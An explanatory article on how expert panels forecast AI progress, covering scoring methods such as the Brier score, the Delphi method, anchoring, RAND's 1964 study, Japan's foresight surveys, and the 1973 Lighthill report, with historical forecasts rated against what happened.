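# Expert reports on AI in 2030: how panels make their forecasts, and how the forecasts have fared

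## What a forecast for a fixed year is and how it is scored

Expert forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are published judgements about what computer systems will be able to do, or how widely people will use them, by a stated future year, called the horizon year. Specialists have made such forecasts since at least the 1950s, and governments use them in decisions about research funding, schools and regulation. An expert panel is a group of people chosen for their knowledge who write or supply a report's forecasts. In 2016, a panel at Stanford University wrote about life in 2030, which is now the most common horizon year. As of December 2026, forecasts for 2030 can be on or off course, but nobody can yet call most of them right or wrong.

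### Forecasts, targets and scenarios

A forecast is what its maker thinks will happen, unlike a target, which is what somebody wants to happen. According to the OTexts textbook chapter *Forecasting, planning and goals*, businesses often confuse the two and set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic.

The European Union has both a target and a forecast for 2030. The target is for 75% of companies to use AI, cloud computing and/or big data. The European Commission (2024) forecast that, on current trends, 64% of businesses would use cloud services by 2030, 50% big data and only 17% AI. If exactly 17% of firms used AI in 2030, the AI forecast would be perfect, even if the EU missed its target. The 17% is also a conditional forecast, meaning that it applies only if a certain condition is met, in this case that the trends of the time continue.

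They did not. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, counted 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees using AI in 2024 and 19.95% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The share passed the figure for 2030 five years early. (The same rise appears as 48% in Digital Watch's *EU’s 2026 State of the Digital Decade report highlights progress* (2026). Both numbers are correct: 6.5 percentage points is 48% of the starting 13.5.)

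A scenario describes what might happen, without claiming that it will. Britain's Government Office for Science published five in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). To build the first version in 2023, it took five large uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. The current scenarios range from a slowdown in AI progress to a runaway acceleration, and the office doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Nobody can score the set, because almost any outcome in 2030 will resemble some part of it. The publication also contains forecasts. One of its findings is that by 2030 AI systems will likely operate even more autonomously than they do now, which could turn out to be false.

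### Four ways to get a forecast out of experts

The oldest method is the committee. Members meet, argue, and publish wording that all of them will sign. Prose can include reasons and exceptions that a number cannot, but it can also hide disagreement, even from the people who wrote it. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* gives an example from his years on the board that drafted American intelligence estimates. In March 1951 the board agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had meant, and he answered about 65 to 35 in favour. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, so the board had agreed on the sentence without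 noticing that its members disagreed on whether an attack was probable.

In a Delphi survey, experts fill in a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers send back a summary of the group's answers, and everyone may revise their own before the next round. Anonymity stops famous or talkative members from swaying the others. But seeing the summary can lead participants to move towards the group's answer, so close agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the group is right.

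A one-round survey questions a larger group once and publishes the spread of their answers, which keeps disagreement visible. It is cheap to run, but its results depend heavily on who answers and how the organisers word the questions, and respondents usually lose nothing by being wrong.

In a scored tournament, entrants give probabilities for precisely worded events, and the organisers grade these forecasts once the outcomes are known. Only this method has a built-in penalty for error. It suits short horizons best, because entrants can't be scored on a question about 2030 until its outcome is settled.

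### Capability and deployment

Suppose a phone app can translate a spoken restaurant order from Polish into English with very few mistakes. That is a capability, something an AI system can do when tested, and a tester with a list of sentences could establish it in an afternoon. Deployment is how much people actually use a system in ordinary life and work, such as how many restaurants take orders through the app. It depends on the price, habit, how noisy the kitchen is, and who is responsible when a customer with a nut allergy gets the wrong dish.

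A forecaster can be right about how capable AI becomes and badly wrong about how widely it is used. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 42% of firms in Denmark used AI in 2025, compared with 5.2% in Romania. Firms in both countries can buy much the same software. Some of it may work less well in Romanian, but that could hardly explain an eightfold difference. The British scenarios also treat capability and adoption separately. AI progress slows by the same amount in two of the five, but firms and public bodies adopt AI widely in only one of them.

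### Anchoring

People who estimate an unknown quantity tend to start from a number already in view and adjust it too little. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) and demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel in front of their subjects to get a random number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

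People can also produce the starting number themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had multiplied the first few numbers and then raised the result by far too little.

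The two psychologists traced over-optimism about plans to the same habit. In one experiment, most people preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red to a bet on a single draw from a bag that was half red. The seven draws succeed 48% of the time and the single draw 50%, but people had anchored on the 90%. Bringing a new technology into daily use often requires a similar series of steps, where each looks likely to succeed but the chance that all of them do is close to 50%.

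Anchoring can affect AI forecasting at two points. A panel may start from a figure it has read, such as a company's announced launch date, and adjust it too little. Readers such as journalists, ministries and the next panel may then start from the panel's figure. The first effect makes the forecast less accurate if the original figure was poor, while the second spreads the forecast whether or not it is accurate. Each effect needs its own evidence.

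Seeing a number does not always change people's answers. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave three of four groups access to official numerical ranges for words such as "likely", then asked all four what numbers they would personally attach to those words. The groups' answers did not differ significantly. The wheel's number may have had such a strong effect in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment partly because subjects had to compare the quantity with it before answering. The fact that a panel had seen a figure is therefore a reason to suspect anchoring, but does not prove it.

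### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to decide whether the event happened. Deciding this by a stated rule is called resolution. The EU's 17% figure is easy to resolve because Eurostat publishes the share of firms every year and defines which firms it counts. The 75% target is harder to resolve because the "and/or" in the Commission's announcement makes it unclear whether a firm with cloud storage but no AI counts towards it.

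Once forecasts carry probabilities and have resolved, the usual measure is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it at the United States Weather Bureau because forecasters were tempted to play the scoring system instead of saying what they believed. For events that either happen or do not, the modern form is

B = (1/n) × Σ (f − o)²

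where f is the probability given, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own scale runs from 0 to 2.)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that the local hospital will use AI to read X-rays by a certain date, and a 70% chance that the town's buses will run without drivers by then. When the date arrives, the hospital is using AI, but the buses still have drivers. The first forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, the second (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, and the average is 0.25. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% to both questions would also have scored 0.25. If the forecaster had given both events a 100% chance, the average would have been 0.5.

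Because the error is squared, forecasters can expect the best (lowest) score when they state the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is p but states f can expect a score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The stated forecast doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when f equals p. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%.

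A score also needs a baseline for comparison. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored a worse 0.42, so the forecaster could evidently tell wet days from dry ones.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely will occur. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way and found that when the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Overconfidence of this sort is common. Tversky and Kahneman described studies in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity. About 30% of the true values fell outside those ranges, compared with the 2% expected from good calibration.

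A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict which days will be wet. Testing calibration also takes many forecasts. A panel report with a dozen predictions, most of them about related technologies, has too few to judge its calibration with confidence, even if every prediction includes a probability.

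### Why "likely" and "soon" have no score

Most panel reports give words instead of probabilities, so one sentence can cover very different forecasts. Two members of Kent's board approved the same sentence about an attack on Yugoslavia, one with 20% in mind and the other with 80%. The attack never came, so the first would have earned a Brier score of 0.04, which is excellent, and the second 0.64, which is very poor.

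The spread is just as wide among ordinary readers. *CAPphrase*, by Kucharski, used an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put a percentage on each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026) tabulated the answers in *Tidy Tuesday*. The median for "likely" was 75%, and the middle 80% of answers ran from 60% to 85%. The middle 80% ran from 15% to 60% for "could happen" and from 25% to 80% for "realistic possibility", which the British government officially defines as a 40–50% chance (Kucharski, *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*). The participants were mostly native English speakers and highly educated, so the wider public may well differ more.

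Official definitions of words such as "likely" would help more if they agreed and if readers looked at them. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for 55–80%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for anything above 66%. Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what numbers the writers had meant. Without definitions, readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. A link to a table of definitions raised the overlap only to 39%, and fewer than half of those offered the link clicked on it. Printing the numbers in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66%.

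"Soon" has a different defect, which is that it gives no date on which to check the forecast. A forecaster who wrote "soon" in 2016 can still say so in 2026 without having been wrong on any particular day. In *An Empirical Study on Vague Deictic Temporal Adverbials*, Kenneweg, Balcerak Jackson and colleagues studied expressions such as "recently", whose meaning depends on when they are said and which leave the length of time open. "Soon" works the same way for the future. A forecaster who uses it may not even have a number of years in mind. University of Toronto researchers found that how near an event feels and how many days or months away people think it is do not necessarily change together, according to Neuroscience News' *When Three Months From Now Feel Right Around the Corner*.

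### A plain scale for forecasts without numbers

Forecasts made in words rather than numbers are still worth rating where the facts allow it. A five-point scale is enough if a statement about both capability and deployment gets a separate rating for each.

| Rating | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | The thing described has happened, by the horizon year or before it. |
| On course | The horizon year is still ahead, and the present pace would bring the thing about in time. |
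| Off course | The horizon year is still ahead, and the forecast would need a marked change of pace to come true. |
| Wrong | The horizon year has passed without it, or events have already ruled it out. |
| Too vague to judge | Informed people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it happened. |

The two middle ratings are themselves forecasts, and a forecast can be rated "off course" for being too cautious. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 13.5% in 2024. At that pace it would have reached about 25% by 2030, so the Commission's forecast of 17% already looked low. The share was 20% in 2025, and the forecast can now come true only if many firms stop using AI. It is off course because it was too low, although the Commission could fairly reply that it had said only what would happen if the trends held.

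## The first expert panels: RAND in 1964 and Japan's national surveys

The Delphi survey comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked largely for the American armed forces. RAND had been trying out the method since the late 1940s, but its first well-known forecasts appeared in 1964 in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, for which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked experts about the next fifty years. They argued that governments were already planning schools, cities and weapons around guesses about the distant future, so somebody should at least collect those guesses systematically.

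### The procedure, round by round

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart and never met to argue over the answers.

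In round one of the science panel, for example, members named inventions they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and the organisers cut the list to 49. In round two, members estimated the probability that each invention would arrive in each of several periods, from the next few years to some time after 2013. The organisers used these answers to work out the year by which each member gave the invention a 50% chance of arriving.

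They then put those years in order. The median is the middle year, and the middle half of the answers lies between the lower and upper quartiles. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.

In round three, the organisers told the panel that it broadly agreed on ten inventions, including weather forecasts, and invited objections. They kept 17 of the other 39, described how far members agreed on them, and asked for new dates. They asked anyone whose date fell outside a stated range to give a reason. In round four, members saw the majority view and the dissenters' reasons, then answered again. The table gives the medians for two of the inventions, with the quartiles in brackets.

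| Invention | Round two | Round three | Round four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

On genes, the dissenters wrote that doctors could not reach the embryo they would need to treat, so somebody would first have to learn to grow one outside the womb. Their argument did not move the median, and the range kept shrinking. The drug forecast moved earlier by 67 years in all, even though dissenters argued that research had barely begun and that the public would object. Gordon and Helmer had also reworded the questions along the way, and they were unsure how much of the movement was a real change of mind.

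### What the automation panel expected

The automation panel forecast dates for 25 developments. Gordon and Helmer printed exact median years for a few and drew the others as bars on a graph. The bars are in date order, so the printed medians give a range for each of the others. The table uses those ranges and rates the results on the five-point scale.

| Development | Median date | What happened | Rating |
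|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic look-up of legal information | 1974–1979 | The Lexis database went on sale to American lawyers in 1973. | Borne out |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Free web translators appeared in the late 1990s. Fluent ones came with neural networks from about 2016. | Wrong |
| Automation of office work and services that displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Computers removed some clerical jobs and created others. | Too vague to judge |
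| Automatic interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | In the 1970s the research program MYCIN chose antibiotics about as well as specialists, but only for a few infections, and hospitals did not adopt it. | Too vague to judge |
| Widespread robot services, including housework and refuse collection | 1979–1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners have sold in the millions since 2002, but few homes have a robot that does general housework. | Wrong |
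| A machine that understands IQ tests printed in English and scores above 150 | 1990 | General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task without being built anew for each, could read such tests, diagrams included, by 2023. | Wrong |

The legal database only had to store and retrieve text, which turned out to be much easier than translating a sentence well or tidying a kitchen.

A median date is the year by which a typical panellist thought an event had an even chance of happening, so if the panel was well calibrated, about half the events should happen after their median dates. Panellists also gave the year by which they were 90% sure the event would have happened, which was on average 1.8 times as far ahead. For an event with a median date of 1990, 26 years after the report, the 90% date would be about 2011. By then no machine could sit a general IQ test in the way the panel meant,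 and robots were not doing most of the housework. Fluent translation also missed its 90% date, which by the same arithmetic was 1991 at the latest. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for these three misses.

RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), is more favorable. It counts automatic translators among the forecasts that came true, along with artificial organs and oral contraception. But it ignores when a forecast came true, so a forecast of good translators by the 1970s would pass as easily as a forecast of good translators by 2020.

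Readers could even take different dates from the same report. Gordon and Helmer listed household robots as a probable feature of the world in 2100, although the panel's median date for robot services, including housework, was no later than 1990.

The items also mixed capability with deployment, since some were about a machine being available and others about its widespread use. The organisers admitted that they had sometimes asked for a single date for a gradual change. Firschein and colleagues (1973) separated capability from deployment more clearly in a Delphi survey, asking AI experts for one date for a prototype of each product and another for its commercial version.

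### Japan's surveys since 1971

Japan's government has used the method in national surveys of experts roughly every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run them since the fifth, in 1992. The surveys look about thirty years ahead. Specialists draw up a list of "topics", such as the development of an HIV vaccine, and a much larger group of experts then judges how important each one is, when it will happen and what Japan should do to help.

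Japan's surveys use two rounds instead of RAND's four. They repeat the questions to make the results converge and to develop a consensus, according to the economics magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT (2015).

The newest survey, the twelfth, covers about 836 topics in eight fields through 2055, according to NISTEP's call for participants (2024). Experts answered the first questionnaire in June and July 2024, and the second was planned for August and September. Any dates they gave for AI therefore reflect what they knew in mid-2024, and the field has changed a lot since then.

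A survey designed to look thirty years ahead is also imprecise about 2030. Gordon and Helmer found that the gap between the quartiles was, on average, about as long as the wait for the event. If the same held in Japan, a topic with a median of 2030 would have quartiles of roughly 2028 and 2034.

### How many of the Japanese forecasts came true

The surveys are old enough for NISTEP to check their forecasts. As part of the ninth survey, twelve expert panels marked each topic from the first five as fully, partly or not realised. Yoshiko Yokoo reported in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011) that about 70% had come true at least in part. The last three columns show how each survey's topics stood about twenty years later, using figures from *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) by the Institute for Future Engineering,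 a Japanese research institute.

| Survey | Topics | Responses | Horizon | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 2,482 | 2000 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1,316 | 2005 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1,727 | 2010 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2,007 | 2015 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2,385 | 2020 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

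Most of the topics counted as realised were only partly realised. Of the topics in the 1992 survey, 68% counted as realised, but only 10% were fully realised. The fully realised share fell with every survey, perhaps because the topics became harder. Yokoo notes that later surveys included more fundamental science.

The assessors defined "partly realised" loosely, to include topics that had come about only in part and topics that looked realised from some viewpoints but not others. One 1992 topic was AI that mimics the brain's thought processes, which experts had expected in 2017. The assessors marked it as partly realised at the end of 2009, eight years early. Informed people could disagree about whether that was true in 2009, so "too vague to judge" would fit at least as well.

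The assessors did not compare dates either, because they often found it hard to tell which year a topic had come true. A topic that came true fifteen years late therefore counts the same as one that came true on time. The 70% also lacks a baseline. Committees tend to choose topics that people want and are already working on, and many of those might come true whatever date the experts gave. The dates do show some sign of skill, however, because topics that experts expected early had generally come true more often.

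The Institute for Future Engineering tightened the procedure when it later checked the surveys from the 1990s. It looked for published evidence to support each "realised" verdict and sent experts a questionnaire about topics it could not judge objectively, according to *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023).

In Yokoo's account, a high share of information technology topics were fully realised. Medicine, health and the life sciences did well once partial successes were counted, while transport and energy did badly. Experts in the 1971 survey expected a worldwide booking network for travel and hotels by 1980 and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987, and Yokoo lists both among the successes. The same survey forecast traffic control systems for big cities by 1983, but the next four surveys moved the date to 1996, 1997, 1998 and then 2003. Each of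 the five surveys placed the systems between 11 and 19 years in the future.

The reasons for failure also differed by field. The assessors blamed technical problems for more than 75% of the failures in medicine. In energy and transport, cost was another major obstacle. In information technology, a different invention had often removed the need for the predicted one. In 1992, experts thought that ISDN, a kind of digital telephone line, would link almost every country by 2004. They were right that people would want to send data all over the world, but the internet made the ISDN network unnecessary.

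Experts were probably too cautious about the life sciences. They expected 46 of the 1992 life science topics to be realised after 2010, but the assessors counted 29 of them as at least partly realised by the end of 2009. Generous marking may explain some of this, but the assessors found only one or two early arrivals in energy and in space, where experts had also expected long waits.

### Knowledge or conformity

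For the typical question that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the gap between the quartiles shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. The automation panel converged least, with the gap shrinking to 73% of its original width. Members may have learned from one another, or they may have given way to the group. The organisers wrote that feedback exerted "anonymous social pressure", though they thought it milder than the pressure of a meeting.

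RAND's figures can't settle the question, partly because the panels' membership kept changing. The published percentages imply that the automation panel had 26 participants. Only four answered all four questionnaires, and eleven answered just one.

The organisers also changed the wording of the questions. The IQ item began as a question about when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the respondents answered "never". They replaced this with a question about when a machine would comprehend IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. After the organisers explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to printed questions, the median became 1990 and the quartiles 1984 and 2000. Much of this convergence looks like respondents agreeing on what the question meant.

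Japan's surveys are a cleaner test because the same people answer the same questions twice. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that the range of dates narrowed by five years for about half of the topics. For about a fifth of topics, the forecast date was two or three years later in the second round. If everyone had just moved towards the median, the range would have narrowed without changing the median. Some respondents may have reconsidered the difficulties, or those who gave early dates may have been more likely to skip the second round.

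None of this shows whether the revised answers were better, so RAND tested groups on questions whose answers it could look up. Norman Dalkey's *The Delphi Method* (1969) describes his 1968 experiments, in which groups estimated facts of the kind found in an almanac. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's estimate more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made it less accurate.

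There is also experimental evidence of conformity. In a Delphi survey about teacher training in Virginia, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant falsely told participants that the group had rated one item highly. Participants then raised their own ratings of it, although they had learned nothing true about the item.

The two results are consistent. Moving towards the middle helps when some members roughly know the answer and the others are guessing, as with facts from an almanac. It doesn't help when the whole group shares a mistake or when the middle figure is wrong. Nobody in 1964 knew when household robots would arrive, so Dalkey's experiments only weakly support forecasts of that sort.

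Harold Sackman's *Delphi Critique* (1975) attacked the method more broadly, drawing on about 150 Delphi studies. He argued that pressure to conform produced much of the agreement, and that users of Delphi had neglected the usual scientific standards for questionnaires. He acknowledged that some of his case rested on illustrative examples rather than a direct examination of every relevant study.

A group can also converge on a date that a few of its members rightly doubt. In Japan's 1997 survey, the experts' forecast for cloning livestock from body cells was 2015. In February 1997, just after they had answered, scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, a clone of this kind who was already seven months old. Yokoo treats this as a typical weakness of the method, because a median may not reflect a far-sighted minority. Gordon and Helmer had seen this danger in 1964. They regretted not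 pressing dissenters harder for their reasons, and thought they should have let the panel criticise those reasons, even if that took another round.

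## The Lighthill report of 1973: a pessimistic official judgement

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, wanted an opinion on the prospects of AI. It asked one person from outside the field rather than convening a panel. He was James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids and aircraft noise. He finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with comments from four other scientists. The collection is known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill was pessimistic about AI, and his readers at the council controlled the field's funding.

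### Why the council asked an outsider

The council's official reason for commissioning the report was that it had received a growing number of applications for AI grants and needed a general view of the subject. Lighthill promised only to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading, conversation and letters.

The council was also concerned with one laboratory in particular, Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh. The group was the most important in Britain, and it wanted an expensive American computer, the PDP-10, that most American AI researchers used. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes friction at Edinburgh and a council worried about costs. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's private papers to show that the council gave him a preliminary steer. Agar adds that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close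 to practical problems. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

### Three categories

Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. Category A, "advanced automation", was work on machines for useful jobs such as reading print or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both had made respectable but disappointing progress and could each be judged by the standards of a neighbouring field.

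The B in category B stood for both "building robots" and "bridge". Lighthill's robots included any program that imitated a human ability without doing a useful job, so he put chess programs in this category, along with machines that stacked toy blocks. He thought such work was justified mainly by what it could contribute to A and C, and that it was contributing too little. Without a link between A and C, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

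Michie disliked this scheme, but he may have been its source. Agar found that Michie's 1964 survey for the council pictured the field as a dumb-bell, with automation at one end and brain research at the other, joined by a bridge labelled with a question mark.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments: researchers had not recognised how fast the number of possibilities grows as a problem gets larger. If a program has n options at each of r steps, it faces nʳ possible sequences. With ten options, three steps give 1,000 sequences and ten steps give 10 billion. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would take under three hours to check every ten-step sequence, but about 32 years to check every fifteen-step sequence. A computer a thousand times faster would manage only three more steps in the same time.

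Programs could avoid most of this searching by using heuristics, rules of thumb about which options to consider, but people had to supply the rules. DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory readings, succeeded because its designers had built a great deal of chemical knowledge into it. The best chess programs played at the level of English county club players, and Lighthill gave most of the credit to the people who had written their formulas for judging a position.

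He made the same point about the most admired program of the day, written by Terry Winograd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill praised it at length, but noted that a large computer was only just sufficient for a slow conversation about a table top. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the method from being extended to a much wider subject. A general-purpose program that could solve problems as people do seemed to him "as remote as ever".

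### What Lighthill expected by the late 1990s

Lighthill looked 25 years ahead and refused to speculate beyond 2000. He expected substantial progress in categories A and C, mostly where researchers worked closely with engineers, psychologists or biologists. He thought category B would keep disappointing people and lose prestige, then funding, until AI broke up as a field. He also endorsed the view that nobody in the 20th century would build a highly general system that could learn for itself and handle a large body of knowledge.

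Some respected AI researchers had told Lighthill the opposite, writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill suggested comparing such claims with how earlier ones had turned out. One of many earlier claims came from Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who declared in 1960 that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years".

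### The replies and the televised debate

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote the longest of the published replies. He said that B should stand for "basic" research, whose aim was to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour, whether in people or machines. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were trying, among other things, to learn how to use heuristics. Nobody could yet know how much heuristics could achieve, so he considered Lighthill's doubts about them almost "an act of faith". Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill and thought AI researchers were claiming credit for ideas from elsewhere.

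Michie complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' work without asking for their opinions. Michie compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight rather than for their own sake.

John McCarthy of Stanford, who had given artificial intelligence its name, made a similar objection in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*. He argued that Lighthill's categories left out what he considered the field's main scientific work, the study of problem solving itself. He also corrected Lighthill on chess. Experiments had shown that programs usually lost because they failed to examine the right moves, not because they misjudged the positions they did examine. But McCarthy criticized the field too, complaining that too many researchers made a computer do something new and published the result without explaining what it taught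 them, and that some inventors of general schemes had made predictions that failed.

In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London titled *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory opposed Lighthill. In his notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy compared chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it is small and breeds quickly, and asked whether Lighthill would advocate doing genetics on elephants.

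In a letter to the producer, McCarthy (1974) called the editing fair but regretted the loss of one exchange, in which Lighthill said that hydrodynamics, his own subject, was also to some extent played out, and McCarthy joked about it. McCarthy thought the remark could have helped scientists who knew more about physics than about AI to judge how much of Lighthill's pessimism was a matter of temperament.

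### What happened to the money

The introduction to the report's online edition describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council that lasted almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale. The next major effort grew out of a council meeting in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey Programme, a national computing project. According to Agar, Needham and a colleague recommended significantly upgrading staff and facilities at Edinburgh that autumn. Lighthill was still defending the changes that had followed his report.

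Popular histories such as Techopedia's also blame the report for an international "AI winter" from 1974 to 1980. Haigh disputes that this winter happened. Membership of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Some elite American laboratories did suffer, but Haigh points instead to Congress, which in 1973 barred the Pentagon's research agency, the source of much of their funding, from supporting projects without a direct military use.

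Haigh's figures for society membership are evidence against a general collapse of the field, but they measure interest, so they can't show how much grant money researchers had. The case that Lighthill's report did damage is stronger for Britain, although even there the council may have used it to justify cuts it already wanted.

### The American report on machine translation

Seven years before the *Lighthill Report*, an American committee had reached a similar verdict on machine translation, one application of AI. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to investigate progress in the field. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, chaired it, and its members included linguists and computer scientists.

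ALPAC collected more evidence than Lighthill did. It examined the demand for translation, the supply of translators, and the cost and speed of their work. It found no shortage of translators, and machine output needed so much correction that it cost more than human translation. The committee also published an experiment in which readers rated sentences from human and machine translations of Russian scientific writing on how easy they were to understand and how much of the original information they had lost. The machine translations did clearly worse on both measures.

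The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended spending on linguistics and on tools to help human translators. Haigh recounts that American funding for machine translation then dried up. Lighthill later cited the committee's conclusion as careful and still valid in light of later developments, so the two reports are not fully independent evidence.

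### How the judgements compare with the record

The table rates the main forecasts on the five-point scale.

| Forecast | What happened | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthill: no highly general, self-organising system with a large knowledge base in the 20th century | General-purpose models arrived in the early 2020s. | Borne out |
| Lighthill: the 1970s are too early to start work on teaching programs that converse about a whole subject | Programs that could do this well also arrived in the 2020s. | Borne out |
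| Lighthill: AI breaks up as a field by about 1997 | Speech and vision researchers formed their own communities, but American researchers also founded a national AI association in 1979. | Too vague to judge |
| Lighthill's correspondents: machines may exceed human intelligence by 2000 | No machine came close outside narrow tasks. | Wrong |
| ALPAC: no predictable prospect of useful machine translation | A Canadian system was translating weather forecasts by 1977. Fluent translation of general text took until about 2016. | Too vague to judge |

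How accurate ALPAC's forecast was depends on what "useful" means. For general text, it was much closer to what happened than the forecast of RAND's automation panel, which had expected grammatical translation in the 1970s.

Lighthill's technical criticisms were largely right when he made them. The combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle, and computer scientists soon proved that many problems AI researchers cared about belonged to classes with no known efficient general solution. Programs of the 1970s did depend on knowledge people had put in by hand.

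Lighthill was much less reliable about particular applications. He wrote that machine reading of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach" and that the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". He also thought that learning from many speakers would work only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. By the late 1990s banks and post offices were using machines that read handwriting, and in 1997 shops began selling software that took dictation at normal speed. These systems learned most of what they needed from large collections of examples, not from rules written by hand. Lighthill was right about the programs he saw, but he underestimated what other methods could do within the 25 years his forecast covered.

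Both sides misjudged chess. McCarthy lost a £250 bet that a computer would beat the Scottish master David Levy by 1978. He also expected that programs would need to recognise patterns as human players do to reach master level. But in 1983 the program Belle reached that level mainly by searching more positions on special hardware, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in much the same way. Because of the combinatorial explosion, faster computers could look only a few moves further ahead, but that was enough to beat the best human players.

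### Can a pessimistic report make itself come true?

Lighthill forecast that basic AI research would lose its funding, and he sent this forecast to its funders. He knew that their decisions could shape the field's future in Britain. If a funder believes such a report and cuts its grants, students and staff may leave, and the smaller field will produce fewer results. The next reviewer will find a stagnant field, and the original forecast will seem accurate because the funder acted on it.

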